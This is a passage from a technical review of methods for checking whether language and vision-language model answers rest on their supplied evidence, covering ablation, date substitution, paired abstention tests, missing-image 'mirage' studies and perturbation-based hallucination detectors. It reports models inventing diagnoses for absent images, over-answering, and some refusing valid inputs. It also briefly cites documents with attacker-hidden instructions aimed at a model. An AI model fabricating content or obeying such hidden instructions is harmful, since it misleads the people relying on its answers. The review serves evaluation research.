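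Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models on some of the material and comparing how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the same passages before and after. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Training can change a model in other ways, so new knowledge may not explain the whole difference. The methods also failed to identify which passages the model had already learned.

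Altering the evidence is a clearer test than removing it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that reports the false date has used the passages, while one that repeats the original has used its memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be tested this way came from memory. The models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% or more of these claims from memory, so a citation is poor evidence that the model used the source.

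The way the tester makes the substitution matters a good deal:

- **Distance from the true value.** When the false date was 2 to 5 years off, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases. When it was 120 to 200 years off, the rate was 16.3%. A plausible replacement is less likely to push the model back to its memory.
- **Leftover copies.** Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.
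- **Objections.** In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B reported the date in the passages, gave the date it remembered and said that the source seemed wrong. A scoring rule that looks only for one date or the other can't classify this response.

The researchers then used these results to test ten ways of telling which claims came from memory. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the passages gave an average AUROC of 0.79. Averaging the same kind of comparison over the sentence gave 0.67 to 0.70, and methods that removed single passages gave 0.59 to 0.67. Even the best method was too inaccurate to act on, given how few claims came from memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that the comparison measures what the model knew rather than what it used. If a model copies a date from a passage but could also have recalled it, its predictions with and without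 the passage will differ little.

Entailment classifiers did no better than chance on these claims. Abbas and colleagues think this is because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That can't be the whole explanation here, since Abbas and colleagues had removed the remembered date from the passages. The classifiers may have been poor at comparing dates.

Duplicated evidence causes false alarms in methods that remove one passage at a time, as the amoxicillin table illustrates. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports the same effect in long documents with text and charts when testers mask one part of a page at a time. A procedure that looks for the part an answer depends on and discards ambiguous cases kept 78 of 115 questions whose evidence appeared once on the page, but only 11 of the 30 whose evidence was duplicated there.

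Split evidence has a similar effect. If one passage gives the diagnosis and another names the drug, removing either affects only some of the words in "She is taking amoxicillin for pneumonia", so each drop is modest. Bouke suggests dividing the text to match the evidence, and a tester can also remove related passages together. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, did this with an Australian guide to criminal law. They removed the supporting passage and everything else under the same section heading, so that a neighbouring passage couldn't supply the same evidence. They then added passages on other topics, which kept the total at ten. This deals with another problem Bouke mentions, which is that deleting text shortens the input and shifts what follows, and this can change the score even if the deleted text was irrelevant.

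### Unsupported sentences that pass

An invented sentence can pass as grounded because it fits the topic of the evidence. For example, a sentence about metformin fits a letter that mentions diabetes. Bouke calls this topical priming.

Vankov and colleagues wrote questions about two sentences in a medical abstract, then scored the answers with the full abstract and again with those two sentences deleted. The average ConSens score fell from 0.95 to 0.27, but some answers still scored close to 1 without the sentences they supposedly relied on. Possible explanations are that the rest of the abstract primed the model or that it repeated the finding.

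Factual ablation suggests fixing this by comparing the evidence with a similar document instead of with nothing. The tester could replace the hospital letter with one that describes another woman with pneumonia and diabetes but names no drugs. Both letters would make metformin more likely by about the same amount, so the gap for the invented sentence should shrink towards zero. Amoxicillin should still lose much of its probability. Finding or writing a suitable replacement takes more work than supplying no letter, and the studies above did not measure how much using one would improve detection of invented sentences.

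Misread evidence is harder to catch. Suppose the letter says that the doctors considered doxycycline but decided against it, and the summary states that she takes doxycycline. The letter is the only reason to name that drug, so the sentence depends strongly on the letter and will probably pass the test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it, and a misread passage causes a statement without supporting it. They therefore added a second step, in which they gave the model only the sentences that had most influenced its statement and asked whether those sentences showed that the statement was correct. This identified wrong answers better than asking the same question about the whole text.

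The test catches some conflicts with the evidence. If the letter clearly contradicts a sentence, removing the letter may make the sentence more likely, as with the footballer in the ConSens example. The gap is then negative, so the test flags the sentence. Bouke's combined detector found contradictions (AUROC 0.777) about as well as invented additions (0.770).

A sentence that repeats a false claim from its source also passes this test, but showing the influential passage at least lets a reviewer question the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on documents in which an attacker had hidden instructions for the model. It ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

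### When another model does the scoring

Bouke scored the answers with models that hadn't written them, so the gap doesn't show whether the model that wrote the answers used its sources.

This may not matter to a doctor who wants to know if the letter supports a sentence. But to find out whether the writing model ignores its sources, researchers have to run it again with altered evidence, as Abbas and colleagues did.

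False alarms also depend on what the scoring model learned in training, so the choice of model matters. Vankov and colleagues chose a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, partly because small models are more likely to follow the supplied text than their own memory. In a test of which of three retrieved documents had most influenced an answer, it reached an AUROC of 0.88, while a 70-billion-parameter version reached 0.82. Size made little difference on their other two tests. In Bouke's study the larger model did better, with 0.745 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.717 for the 1.5-billion one. A larger model may have learned more of the answers in training, but it may also be better at using a long document. Since either effect can be the stronger one, it makes sense to start with a small model and try a larger one only if the small one performs poorly on labelled examples.

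### Asking with and without enough evidence

When Li and colleagues removed the passages that contained an answer, their model usually found another answer in what remained. A careful assistant would say that it couldn't tell. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built PFaithBench to test whether models do this. They pose each question twice, once with enough evidence and once with a key fact removed, blurred or replaced by an irrelevant one. They prompt the model to answer only from the supplied text and otherwise to say "I don't know".

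For the hospital letter, one version might say that she received amoxicillin and the other that she received an antibiotic. Asked which antibiotic, the model should name the drug in the first case and abstain in the second. Zhang and colleagues measure four things:

- **Over-answering** is the share of questions that the model answers without enough evidence.
- **Over-abstention** is the share on which it abstains despite having enough.
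- **Leakage** is the share on which it gives the correct answer without enough evidence, which suggests that it used its memory.
- **Strict paired accuracy** is the share on which it both answers correctly with enough evidence and abstains without it.

They tested 39 open models, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. They counted 35 that leaned towards over-answering, but the averages they report show 34. The table gives the averages for six of the models over four sets of questions.

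| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

Qwen3.6 with reasoning on shows why the questions need to come in pairs. It correctly answered 81.4% of the questions that had enough evidence, more than any other model in the study, so a test with only those questions would have ranked it first. Over-answering also increased in ten of the twelve Qwen models when reasoning was on, so a tester should use the finished system's reasoning setting. The study included no closed models, and its rates may not apply to them.

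Both versions of a pair should also come from the same source. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model on answerable questions from one type of dataset and unanswerable ones from another. It then answered 63.4% of the unanswerable questions of the first type and refused 61.7% of the answerable questions of the second. The model seems to have learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the evidence. A test that takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources could give a high score to a model that had learned the same shortcut.

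A tester can use the paired method on a single answer by removing the passage that seems to support it and asking again:

- If the model now says that it can't tell, the original answer probably depended on that passage. Someone still has to check that the passage supports it.
- If the same answer comes back, the model may have known it or guessed it, or another passage may contain the same fact. The tester can search the remaining text for a copy, then change the fact everywhere and ask once more.
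- If a different answer comes back, the original probably depended on the passage, but the model is also willing to fill gaps. Its answers need closer checking whenever the search step might have missed the right document.

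## Checking answers about images, video and sound

A vision-language model accepts an image as part of its context and writes text about it. Its answer can come from what the picture shows or from what usually goes with the words. Suppose a photo shows a kitchen with a red kettle on the stove and no toaster, and the model writes that there is a kettle on the stove and a toaster by the sink. It may have added the toaster because many kitchens have one.

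Both tests also work on images. Suppose a model describes a photo as showing a kettle, which is there, and a toaster, which isn't. If the tester blurs the photo slightly or crops off a strip of bare wall, the model should still mention the kettle, but it may replace the toaster with a coffee machine. If the tester paints over the kettle, the model should stop mentioning it. The toaster has no pixels to paint over, so the tester has to cover the place where the model put it or replace the whole photo with a blank one. If the model still mentions a toaster, that detail didn't come from the picture.

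Blurring is an invariance test if the kettle stays recognisable and a dependence test if the blur hides it.

### Leaving the image out

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran the simplest dependence test. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them with no image and no mention that one was missing. They counted a "mirage" whenever a model described the absent image without expressing doubt. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompts included extra instructions like those often used in benchmarks, the rate reached 90–100% for most of the models. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

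Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, but the images were missing. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined, and its answers included heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore produce an urgent diagnosis. The diagnoses varied from run to run, so resampling would expose many of them as invented.

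Correct answers don't show that a model used the image either. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy. Part of that is luck, since one benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model that scores 80% with images would keep more than 60% of its accuracy by guessing at random. But they also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat the leading models and outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain that result, which was possible because many of the answers could be inferred from the questions alone.

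GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was removed silently. A tester studying how the model behaves after a failed upload should therefore remove the image without mentioning it.

Asadi and colleagues also used the test to clean up benchmarks, by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks. The method would delete about 49% of five-option questions even if all three models guessed independently at random. It also keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image, which helps explain why GPT-5.1's accuracy on microscopy questions, with the images restored, fell from 61.5% before the cleaning to 15.4% after it, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores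 are suitable only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

To check a single answer, the tester can ask the question with and without the image and compare the replies. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers, but treats the label as a proxy, because the output alone can't show whether the model used an image it was given. As with documents, a model that used the image may give the same reply without it if the answer is easy to guess.

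A blank image is an easy version of the test. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds a harder version, which replaces the correct image with a real one of the same kind, such as another patient's scan. This is like swapping a document for a similar one. Training models to decline eliminated mirages on blank images, but some remained on wrong images, and the models also began to refuse some valid images. A system that passes the blank-image test may therefore still fail when given the wrong scan.

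Before releasing an answer, a system can also check whether the image fits the question. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% in 14 models. They cut the rate to 7.5% with CLIP, a separate model that measures how well images and texts match. This check catches blank and unrelated images, but it doesn't show whether the model used an image that does fit.

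### Blurring the image and rewording the question

The best-known invariance test for images comes from Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*. It varies the picture and the question together:

1. Ask the original question about the original image at a low temperature. This is the answer to check.
2. Blur the image to five different strengths, and have a small language model reword the question five times, more freely each time.
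3. Pair the lightest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on up to the strongest. Ask each pair once at a higher temperature.
4. Group the five answers by meaning and compute their semantic entropy. Flag the original answer if the entropy exceeds 1.

With natural logarithms, a 3–1–1 split of the answers has an entropy of 0.95 and passes, while a 2–2–1 split has 1.05 and fails.

LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model, answered the 218 open-ended questions in the MM-Vet benchmark. The method correctly classified 82.1% of these answers as hallucinated or not, compared with 72.5% for plain semantic entropy. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 20 percentage points across ten models and four benchmarks. The researchers also compared different ways of changing the image.

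| Change to the image | Keeps the meaning, according to the researchers | Answers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | Yes | 82.1% |
| Sharpening | Yes | 74.3% |
| Random noise | Yes | 73.9% |
| Blacking out random pixels | Yes | 73.9% |
| Brightness | Yes | 72.9% |
| Black and white specks | Yes | 72.0% |
| Contrast | Yes | 71.6% |
| Shifting | No | 72.0% |
| Flipping | No | 71.6% |
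| Rotating | No | 70.2% |
| Cropping | No | 67.4% |
| Erasing a square | No | 64.7% |

Rewording the question without changing the picture gave 74.3%. Blurring was the only image change that improved on this, and the improvement was clear. Cropping and erasing did worst, probably because they can remove the object the question is about. A grounded answer may then change too, and the check wrongly flags it as ungrounded.

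Even the advantage of blurring depended on the settings. Other ranges of blur strength scored 74.3–76.2%, and using a larger model to reword the questions lowered the score to 73.4%. All these comparisons used the same 218 questions as the headline result, so the chosen settings may suit those questions unusually well. Later results support this. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested VL-Uncertainty on MM-Vet with two newer models, and its AUROC was lower than that of plain semantic entropy for both (0.659 against 0.716, and 0.693 against 0.722). On AOKVQA, a set of questions that need everyday knowledge, VL-Uncertainty beat semantic entropy for two of five models.

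### Ambiguous pictures

Resampling can miss errors that come from the model misreading the image. In one example from Ta and colleagues, the picture shows a bag that looks rather like a pouch. The model answers "pouch" every time, so the semantic entropy is near zero although the answer is wrong. Adding a little noise to the picture splits the answers between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

Ta and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on VILP, a benchmark of questions whose wording suggests an answer that the picture contradicts. For questions the model answered wrongly, they measured how strongly its internal representation of the image pointed to particular words. When it pointed strongly, semantic entropy tended to be low. Adding noise to those images raised the entropy by 0.16 on average.

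They also found a problem with changing the image and the wording together. They asked each question in every combination of several wordings and several noisy images, then grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common wording accounted for 54% of the answers in an average group, and the most common image for 39%. The answers therefore varied more with the wording than with the image, so a high VL-Uncertainty score may mean only that the model is sensitive to wording.

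Visual semantic entropy keeps the question fixed and adds noise to the image. The tester makes ten noisy copies, gets one answer for each and groups the answers by meaning. The score is the average distance in meaning between two groups picked at random in proportion to their size, so "pouch" and "pocket" add less to it than "pouch" and "bicycle" would. On AOKVQA, its AUROC ranged from 0.724 to 0.798 across five models, compared with 0.622 to 0.775 for ordinary semantic entropy. Most of the gain came from the noise. For Qwen2.5-VL, computing ordinary semantic entropy on noisy images raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761, and switching to the new score raised it to 0.783.

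On VILP, the improvement was large for Qwen2.5-VL (from 0.535 to 0.650) and negligible for Gemma 3 (from 0.660 to 0.665), and both final scores are still low. Evidently, many wrong answers also stay the same when noise is added.

The tester doesn't have to know where to put the noise. Adding noise to only the objects named in the question or answer gave an AUROC of 0.791, compared with 0.783 for the whole picture and 0.752 for everywhere except those objects.

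### Comparing a clean image with a distorted one

VASE, short for vision-amplified semantic entropy, uses distortion in the opposite way. Its developers designed it for questions about medical images, and *UniVRSE* (2025) extends the approach to longer generated reports. The tester collects one set of answers from the original image and another from a distorted copy, groups them by meaning and computes

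VASE = SE(softmax(p + α(p − q)))

Here p lists the share of each meaning among the answers to the original image, q lists the shares for the distorted image, and α, usually 1, sets how much the difference between them counts. Softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and rescaling the results to add up to one. SE is the semantic entropy of those probabilities.

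Suppose a doctor asks which lung has a shadow on an X-ray. With the original image, eight of ten answers are "left" and two are "right". If the answers for the distorted image split five to five, the softmax inputs are 1.1 and −0.1, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.23, and the score is 0.54. If the distorted image also gives eight "left" and two "right", the score rises to 0.65. Plain semantic entropy is 0.50 in both cases.

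VASE tests whether an answer depends on the image, while VL-Uncertainty tests whether it stays the same under changes that should not affect it. Using VASE's formula with a barely visible distortion will therefore penalise grounded answers for staying the same.

The formula also fails to catch a model that ignores the X-ray and always answers "left". If every answer to both images has the same meaning, there is only one group, its probability is 1 and the score is zero, so the model passes.

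*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) introduces a common procedure for comparing such scores. For each question, the procedure collects one low-temperature answer, several random answers to the original image and the same number of answers to distorted copies. It then computes semantic entropy, VASE and RadFlag. RadFlag is the share of random answers to the original image that differ in meaning from the low-temperature answer. The paper tests two ways of grouping the answers, by entailment and by the similarity of their numerical representations.

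VASE gave the most consistent signal across two medical datasets and three models, especially with 10 to 15 samples and answers grouped by similarity. However, Gautam and colleagues chose the similarity threshold that maximised AUROC, which requires labelled answers and may make that grouping look better than it is. Hallucinations were easier to detect in short labels than in full sentences. They were hardest to detect in Med-Gemma, which compresses every image into 256 tokens, and easiest in Qwen2.5-VL, which uses more tokens for more detailed images.

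Semantic entropy and VASE need 20 or more sampled answers per question. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) describes an alternative that needs three passes through the model. *VIHD* (2026) alters the visual information inside the model, at the layers that depend on it most, instead of altering the image file. Both methods suit models with open weights better than hosted ones.

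### Cropping to the object in question

Luo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking*, found that semantic entropy rose quickly when they blurred an image but changed much less when they mixed another picture into its background. It therefore tends to be more useful for detecting vague answers caused by missing information than confident answers drawn from a misleading background.

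They therefore crop the image to what the question is about. An object detector finds the relevant objects, and the tester keeps the smallest rectangle that contains all of them. The background has mostly gone, so a grounded answer should stay the same. The score compares the distributions of meanings before and after the crop:

semantic divergence = Σ P(s | crop) ln [P(s | crop) ÷ P(s | full image)]

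For example, suppose the red kettle stands in front of bright blue tiles and the tester asks what colour the kettle is. With the full photo, eight answers out of ten are "blue" and two are "red". After the crop, one is "blue" and nine are "red". The divergence is 0.1 ln (0.1 ÷ 0.8) + 0.9 ln (0.9 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.15. If the crop had not changed the split, the divergence would have been zero. A meaning that appears only after the crop makes the score infinite, so the tester has to give every meaning a small minimum probability.

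Luo and colleagues combined the divergence with semantic entropy to cover both kinds of error, and allowed every method at most 32 answers. The combination beat semantic entropy alone on three general sets of questions, but only by 0.009 to 0.026 AUROC. On AdVQA, a set of questions written to cause errors, the combination scored 0.768 with InternVL2, compared with 0.755 for semantic entropy alone, and 0.745 with Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.736.

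The choice of crop matters more when the divergence is used alone. Cropping to the relevant objects beat random cropping by 6.5 to 14.0 points. Masking those objects and keeping the background did worse than random cropping in most cases, which makes sense because even a grounded answer should change when the relevant objects are hidden.

The method relies on the object detector. Luo and colleagues found that the detector's errors had little effect, and on a dataset with hand-drawn boxes, the automatic crops worked about as well as crops made from those boxes. A question about something absent, such as the toaster, is harder because the detector may have nothing to crop to.

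### Video, sound and 3D data

Three of the same researchers extended VL-Uncertainty to other media in *Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 24 ways of changing video, audio and point clouds (sets of points in space that represent 3D objects). Changes that kept the meaning generally worked better. Adjusting the speed of a video or the volume of a recording helped, while cropping video frames made the model look more uncertain than it was. As with still images, cutting away part of a scene can change the right answer, so grounded answers vary too.

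Whether a change is neutral also depends on the question. Playing a video faster shouldn't affect an answer about a car's colour, but it could affect one about the car's speed. Volume matters if the question is which of two recordings is louder. A tester should therefore choose changes to suit each question instead of using one list for everything.

The table shows the range of AUROC over three datasets for each medium.

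| Medium | Semantic entropy | Uncertainty-o |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.471–0.591 | 0.524–0.674 |
| Audio | 0.509–0.621 | 0.567–0.777 |
| 3D point clouds | 0.501–0.546 | 0.569–0.665 |

Uncertainty-o did better on all nine datasets, but on two of the three video sets it scored 0.524 and 0.554, little better than guessing. On one of them, changing the video alone gave 0.541, rewording the question alone gave 0.530, and doing both gave 0.554. Five variations worked as well as ten. Pairing light changes to the video with light rewordings of the question also helped, and pairing them at random lowered the score to 0.511.

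The method can also check generated images, video and sound. The tester has a captioning model describe each output, then compares the captions. For images, this reached an AUROC of 0.595. The captioning model can make mistakes, which add to the apparent disagreement.

Other researchers report less favourable results. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on still images, Uncertainty-o scored below plain semantic entropy in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. None of these researchers repeated the tests on video or sound, where there is less evidence.

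### Checking a caption with short questions

A model has more room to invent details in a long description than in a short answer. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LLaVA-1.5, which included a potted plant on the floor in its description of a living room. When asked "Is there a potted plant in the image?", the same model correctly answered "No".

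A tester can check a model's caption by splitting it into single facts, turning each into a yes-or-no question and asking the same model those questions about the same image. A "No" contradicts the caption, so the tester flags that fact. Han and colleagues checked 100 such questions by hand for LLaVA-1.5.

| Subject of the question | "No" answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
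| Whether an object is present | 94% | 97% |
| Relations between objects | 77% | 74% |
| Attributes, such as colour or number | 80% | 82% |

The check looks reliable for objects. For relations, about a quarter of the "Yes" answers were wrong, so a false description such as "the cup is behind the kettle" can easily pass. The six percentages are rough because they come from only 100 questions in total, an average of about 17 each. Han and colleagues used the contradictions to train models to hallucinate less and didn't measure how well the contradictions work as a detector.

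### Asking about a statement and its negation

One weakness of yes-or-no questions is that a model may lean towards "yes". It can then agree that there is a toaster in the kitchen and, a moment later, agree that there isn't. *UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) uses such contradictions. UHP stands for "unique hallucination pattern".

The procedure starts with a yes-or-no question and the model's answer. A language model turns the question into a statement and its negation. The tester then either changes the image in ten ways meant to preserve its content or paraphrases each statement in four ways. This gives four groups of true-or-false judgements, one for each combination of statement (original or negated) and variation (image or wording).

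Suppose the model has said "yes" to "Is there a toaster in the image?" The groups might look like this:

| What varies | "There is a toaster" | "There is no toaster" |
|---|---|---|
| The image (10 versions) | 10 true | 6 true, 4 false |
| The wording (4 versions) | 4 true | 3 true, 1 false |

Each group yields two numbers. The first is the share of judgements that fit the original answer. For the statement, "true" fits, and for the negation, "false" does. The second is the share of pairs of judgements within the group that agree with each other, whether or not they fit the answer. In the example:

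- The two groups for "There is a toaster" score 1 on both measures.
- The negation with varied images scores 0.4 for fit, and 21 of its 45 pairs agree, or 0.47.
- The negation with varied wording scores 0.25 for fit, and three of its six pairs agree, or 0.5.

That makes eight features. Another six are the differences in fit between each pair of groups, such as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the two image groups. A small classifier, trained on labelled answers from the same model, turns the fourteen features into a score. If the check had used only the positive statement, the toaster answer would have appeared perfectly stable.

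Ezzati and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks of visual hallucination, AMBER and PhD. They took 2,000 questions from each and kept 20% for testing. To make the comparison fair, they also trained a classifier on each competing method's score. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | AMBER: UHP / best rival | PhD: UHP / best rival | AMBER, trained on PhD | PhD, trained on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
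| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.845 / 0.761 | 0.791 / 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.678 |
| InternVL-4B | 0.813 / 0.705 | 0.723 / 0.690 | 0.777 | 0.695 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.780 / 0.680 | 0.605 / 0.633 | 0.734 | 0.603 |

UHP clearly outperformed the other methods on AMBER. On PhD with InstructBLIP, six methods outperformed it, including one that simply takes the highest entropy among the model's token predictions. That entropy score takes a single pass but needs token probabilities, while UHP takes 30 calls but needs only the text of the replies.

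The last two columns show how the classifier performs on a new kind of question. With Qwen2.5-VL, training on AMBER and testing on PhD lowered the AUROC from 0.791 to 0.678, below several of the simpler scores trained on PhD itself. The pattern seems to depend partly on the questions as well as the model, so a tester should label some examples of their own before relying on it.

Some details of the paper call for caution. The six differences are calculated from the measures of fit, so they contain no new information, yet adding them raised InstructBLIP's AUROC on AMBER from 0.625 to 0.780. They may make the pattern easier for a small classifier to learn, but with about 400 test questions, part of the increase could be chance. Three rival scores also have the same AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL on both benchmarks to four decimal places, which separate tests would be unlikely to produce.

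A smaller version with ten calls still did well. With Qwen2.5-VL, it reached 0.817 on AMBER, compared with 0.761 for the best rival. The paper mistakenly compares its AMBER results with the rivals' PhD results, but its conclusion holds with the correct figures.

The method covers only yes-or-no questions. Ezzati and colleagues suggest extending it to captions by treating each sentence as the statement and generating its negation. They haven't tested this, because they lack a reliable automatic way to label the sentences.

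### Detectors that ignore the picture

A detector can score well without using the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven methods that detect invented objects in captions from signals the model produces as it writes, such as token probabilities or its attention to parts of the image. It compared them with a rule that uses only a word's position in the caption, which can work because models tend to mention the obvious objects first and invent things later.

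The position rule had an average AUROC of 0.797 across six models, or 0.805 when position was divided by caption length. The best of the seven methods reached 0.813. Two attention-based methods seemed to measure much the same thing as the rule. When the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, the object's score fell under both methods, and its new position explained 93% and 98% of the drop for LLaVA-1.5 13B.

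Chen and colleagues then applied a dependence test to the detectors themselves. They kept the captions and labels but replaced each image with a plain grey one, so a detector that uses the picture should do no better than chance. The methods based on token probabilities fell to chance or below, but the scores of the two attention-based methods hardly changed for LLaVA-1.5 13B. Those two methods also did little better than chance when the prompt asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, which made invented objects appear earlier in the caption.

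The study left out detectors that sample several answers, so it doesn't show whether VL-Uncertainty, VASE or UHP has the same fault. A tester can check each one with the same control, which is to replace the images with grey ones, keep the original answers and labels, and run the detector again. If its AUROC barely drops, the detector is relying on the words rather than the picture.

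## Errors that stay the same when the context changes

The metformin sentence passes an invariance test if the model writes it in every summary of the hospital letter. Such a sentence is a stable error, meaning a wrong answer that the model repeats across samples or variations of context. The questions that C3 labels "biased" also produce stable errors.

### The limit on scores based on agreement

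A detector that only compares answers with one another cannot distinguish ten answers of "amoxicillin" from ten answers of "metformin". Each set has a single meaning, so its semantic entropy is zero, and any other measure of disagreement also gives the same result for both. Only the letter, which the detector does not use, shows which drug has support.

This limits the AUROC that such a detector can reach. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, and that 30 of the wrong answers and 90 of the correct ones never vary. AUROC compares every wrong answer with every correct one, which makes 10,000 pairs. In the best case, the pairs work out like this:

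- The 70 wrong answers that vary all rank as more suspicious than all 100 correct answers. That puts 7,000 pairs in the right order.
- The 30 stable errors tie with the 90 stable correct answers. A tie counts as half, so these 2,700 pairs add 1,350.
- The 30 stable errors rank as less suspicious than the 10 correct answers that vary. These 300 pairs add nothing.

The total is 8,350 out of 10,000, or 0.835. In general, if a share s of errors and a share t of correct answers show no variation,

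highest possible AUROC = (1 − s) + s × t ÷ 2

The formula applies to any suspicion score that increases with disagreement. Whatever the threshold, the detector can catch at most 70 of the 100 errors without flagging every answer. Among the answers that never vary, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Harsher variation can raise the limit by changing some of the stable errors, but it also changes correct answers. If new rewordings cut the share of errors that stay the same (s) from 0.3 to 0.2 and the share of correct answers that do (t) from 0.9 to 0.8, the limit rises to 0.88. If they instead cut s to 0.25 and t to 0.5, it falls to 0.81. Misleading context carries this risk because it changes many correct answers.

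### How common stable errors are

How often errors stay the same depends on which errors a study counts. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled LLaMA3-8B-Instruct ten times per question on SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia passages. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. The share in which all ten had the same meaning could be higher, because answers in different words can mean the same thing.

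With s at 0.12, the limit is at least 0.88 for any t, but semantic entropy scored only 0.705 for this model and dataset. Either many more errors kept the same meaning, or most of the shortfall had other causes, such as correct answers that varied.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked only at very confident errors. They asked open models 22,267 factual questions and picked out the wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. For example, Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, with a mean probability of 0.987. The capital is Regina, but Saskatoon is the largest city, so, like metformin, it is a natural guess.

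When they resampled such errors ten times at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% recurred for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. At a temperature of 1, the rates fell to 44.1% and 49.5%. When the wrong answers did change, they seldom changed to the correct one, which appeared in at most 12.4% of samples even at a temperature of 1.

These are shares of the most confident errors, which made up 9–14% of all wrong answers from these two models. That range covers two conflicting sets of counts in the paper. About 6–10% of all errors were therefore both confident and recurrent at 0.7. Less confident errors can recur too, which would raise the total. The paper is also unclear about what counts as recurring. It can't mean ten identical answers, because some of the average entropies reported are too high for that.

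Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. They don't state which questions these figures cover. Their detailed tests of detectors used only answers with a probability of at least 0.95, 500 wrong and 500 correct per model. Agreement among samples scored 0.535 on those answers for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, so the 0.51 probably describes a similar selection. The formula predicts scores near 0.5 for answers chosen because the model was nearly certain of them.

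The drop to 0.51 therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy fails on instruction-tuned models in general. Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78 for three such models on TriviaQA questions that weren't selected for confidence. The detailed results also contain an error, since they pair the AUROC of 0.516 with a precision-recall area of 1.000, which would require a perfect ranking.

### Post-training as a cause

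Huang and colleagues attribute most confident errors to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The model then goes through preference training, commonly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), where it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better. Some models then receive rewards for answers that a program can verify.

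One version of Llama 3.1 8B has published checkpoints from every stage. The table shows the share of all 22,267 questions that each checkpoint answered with a probability of at least 0.95, and the share of those confident answers that were wrong.

| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
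| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After verified rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

In five other pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. Much of this increase reflects a general rise in confidence, because confident correct answers also became more common. But the share of confident answers that were wrong rose too, from 3–4% to 11–26%.

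The proposed mechanism concerns the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln σ(β × Δ), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

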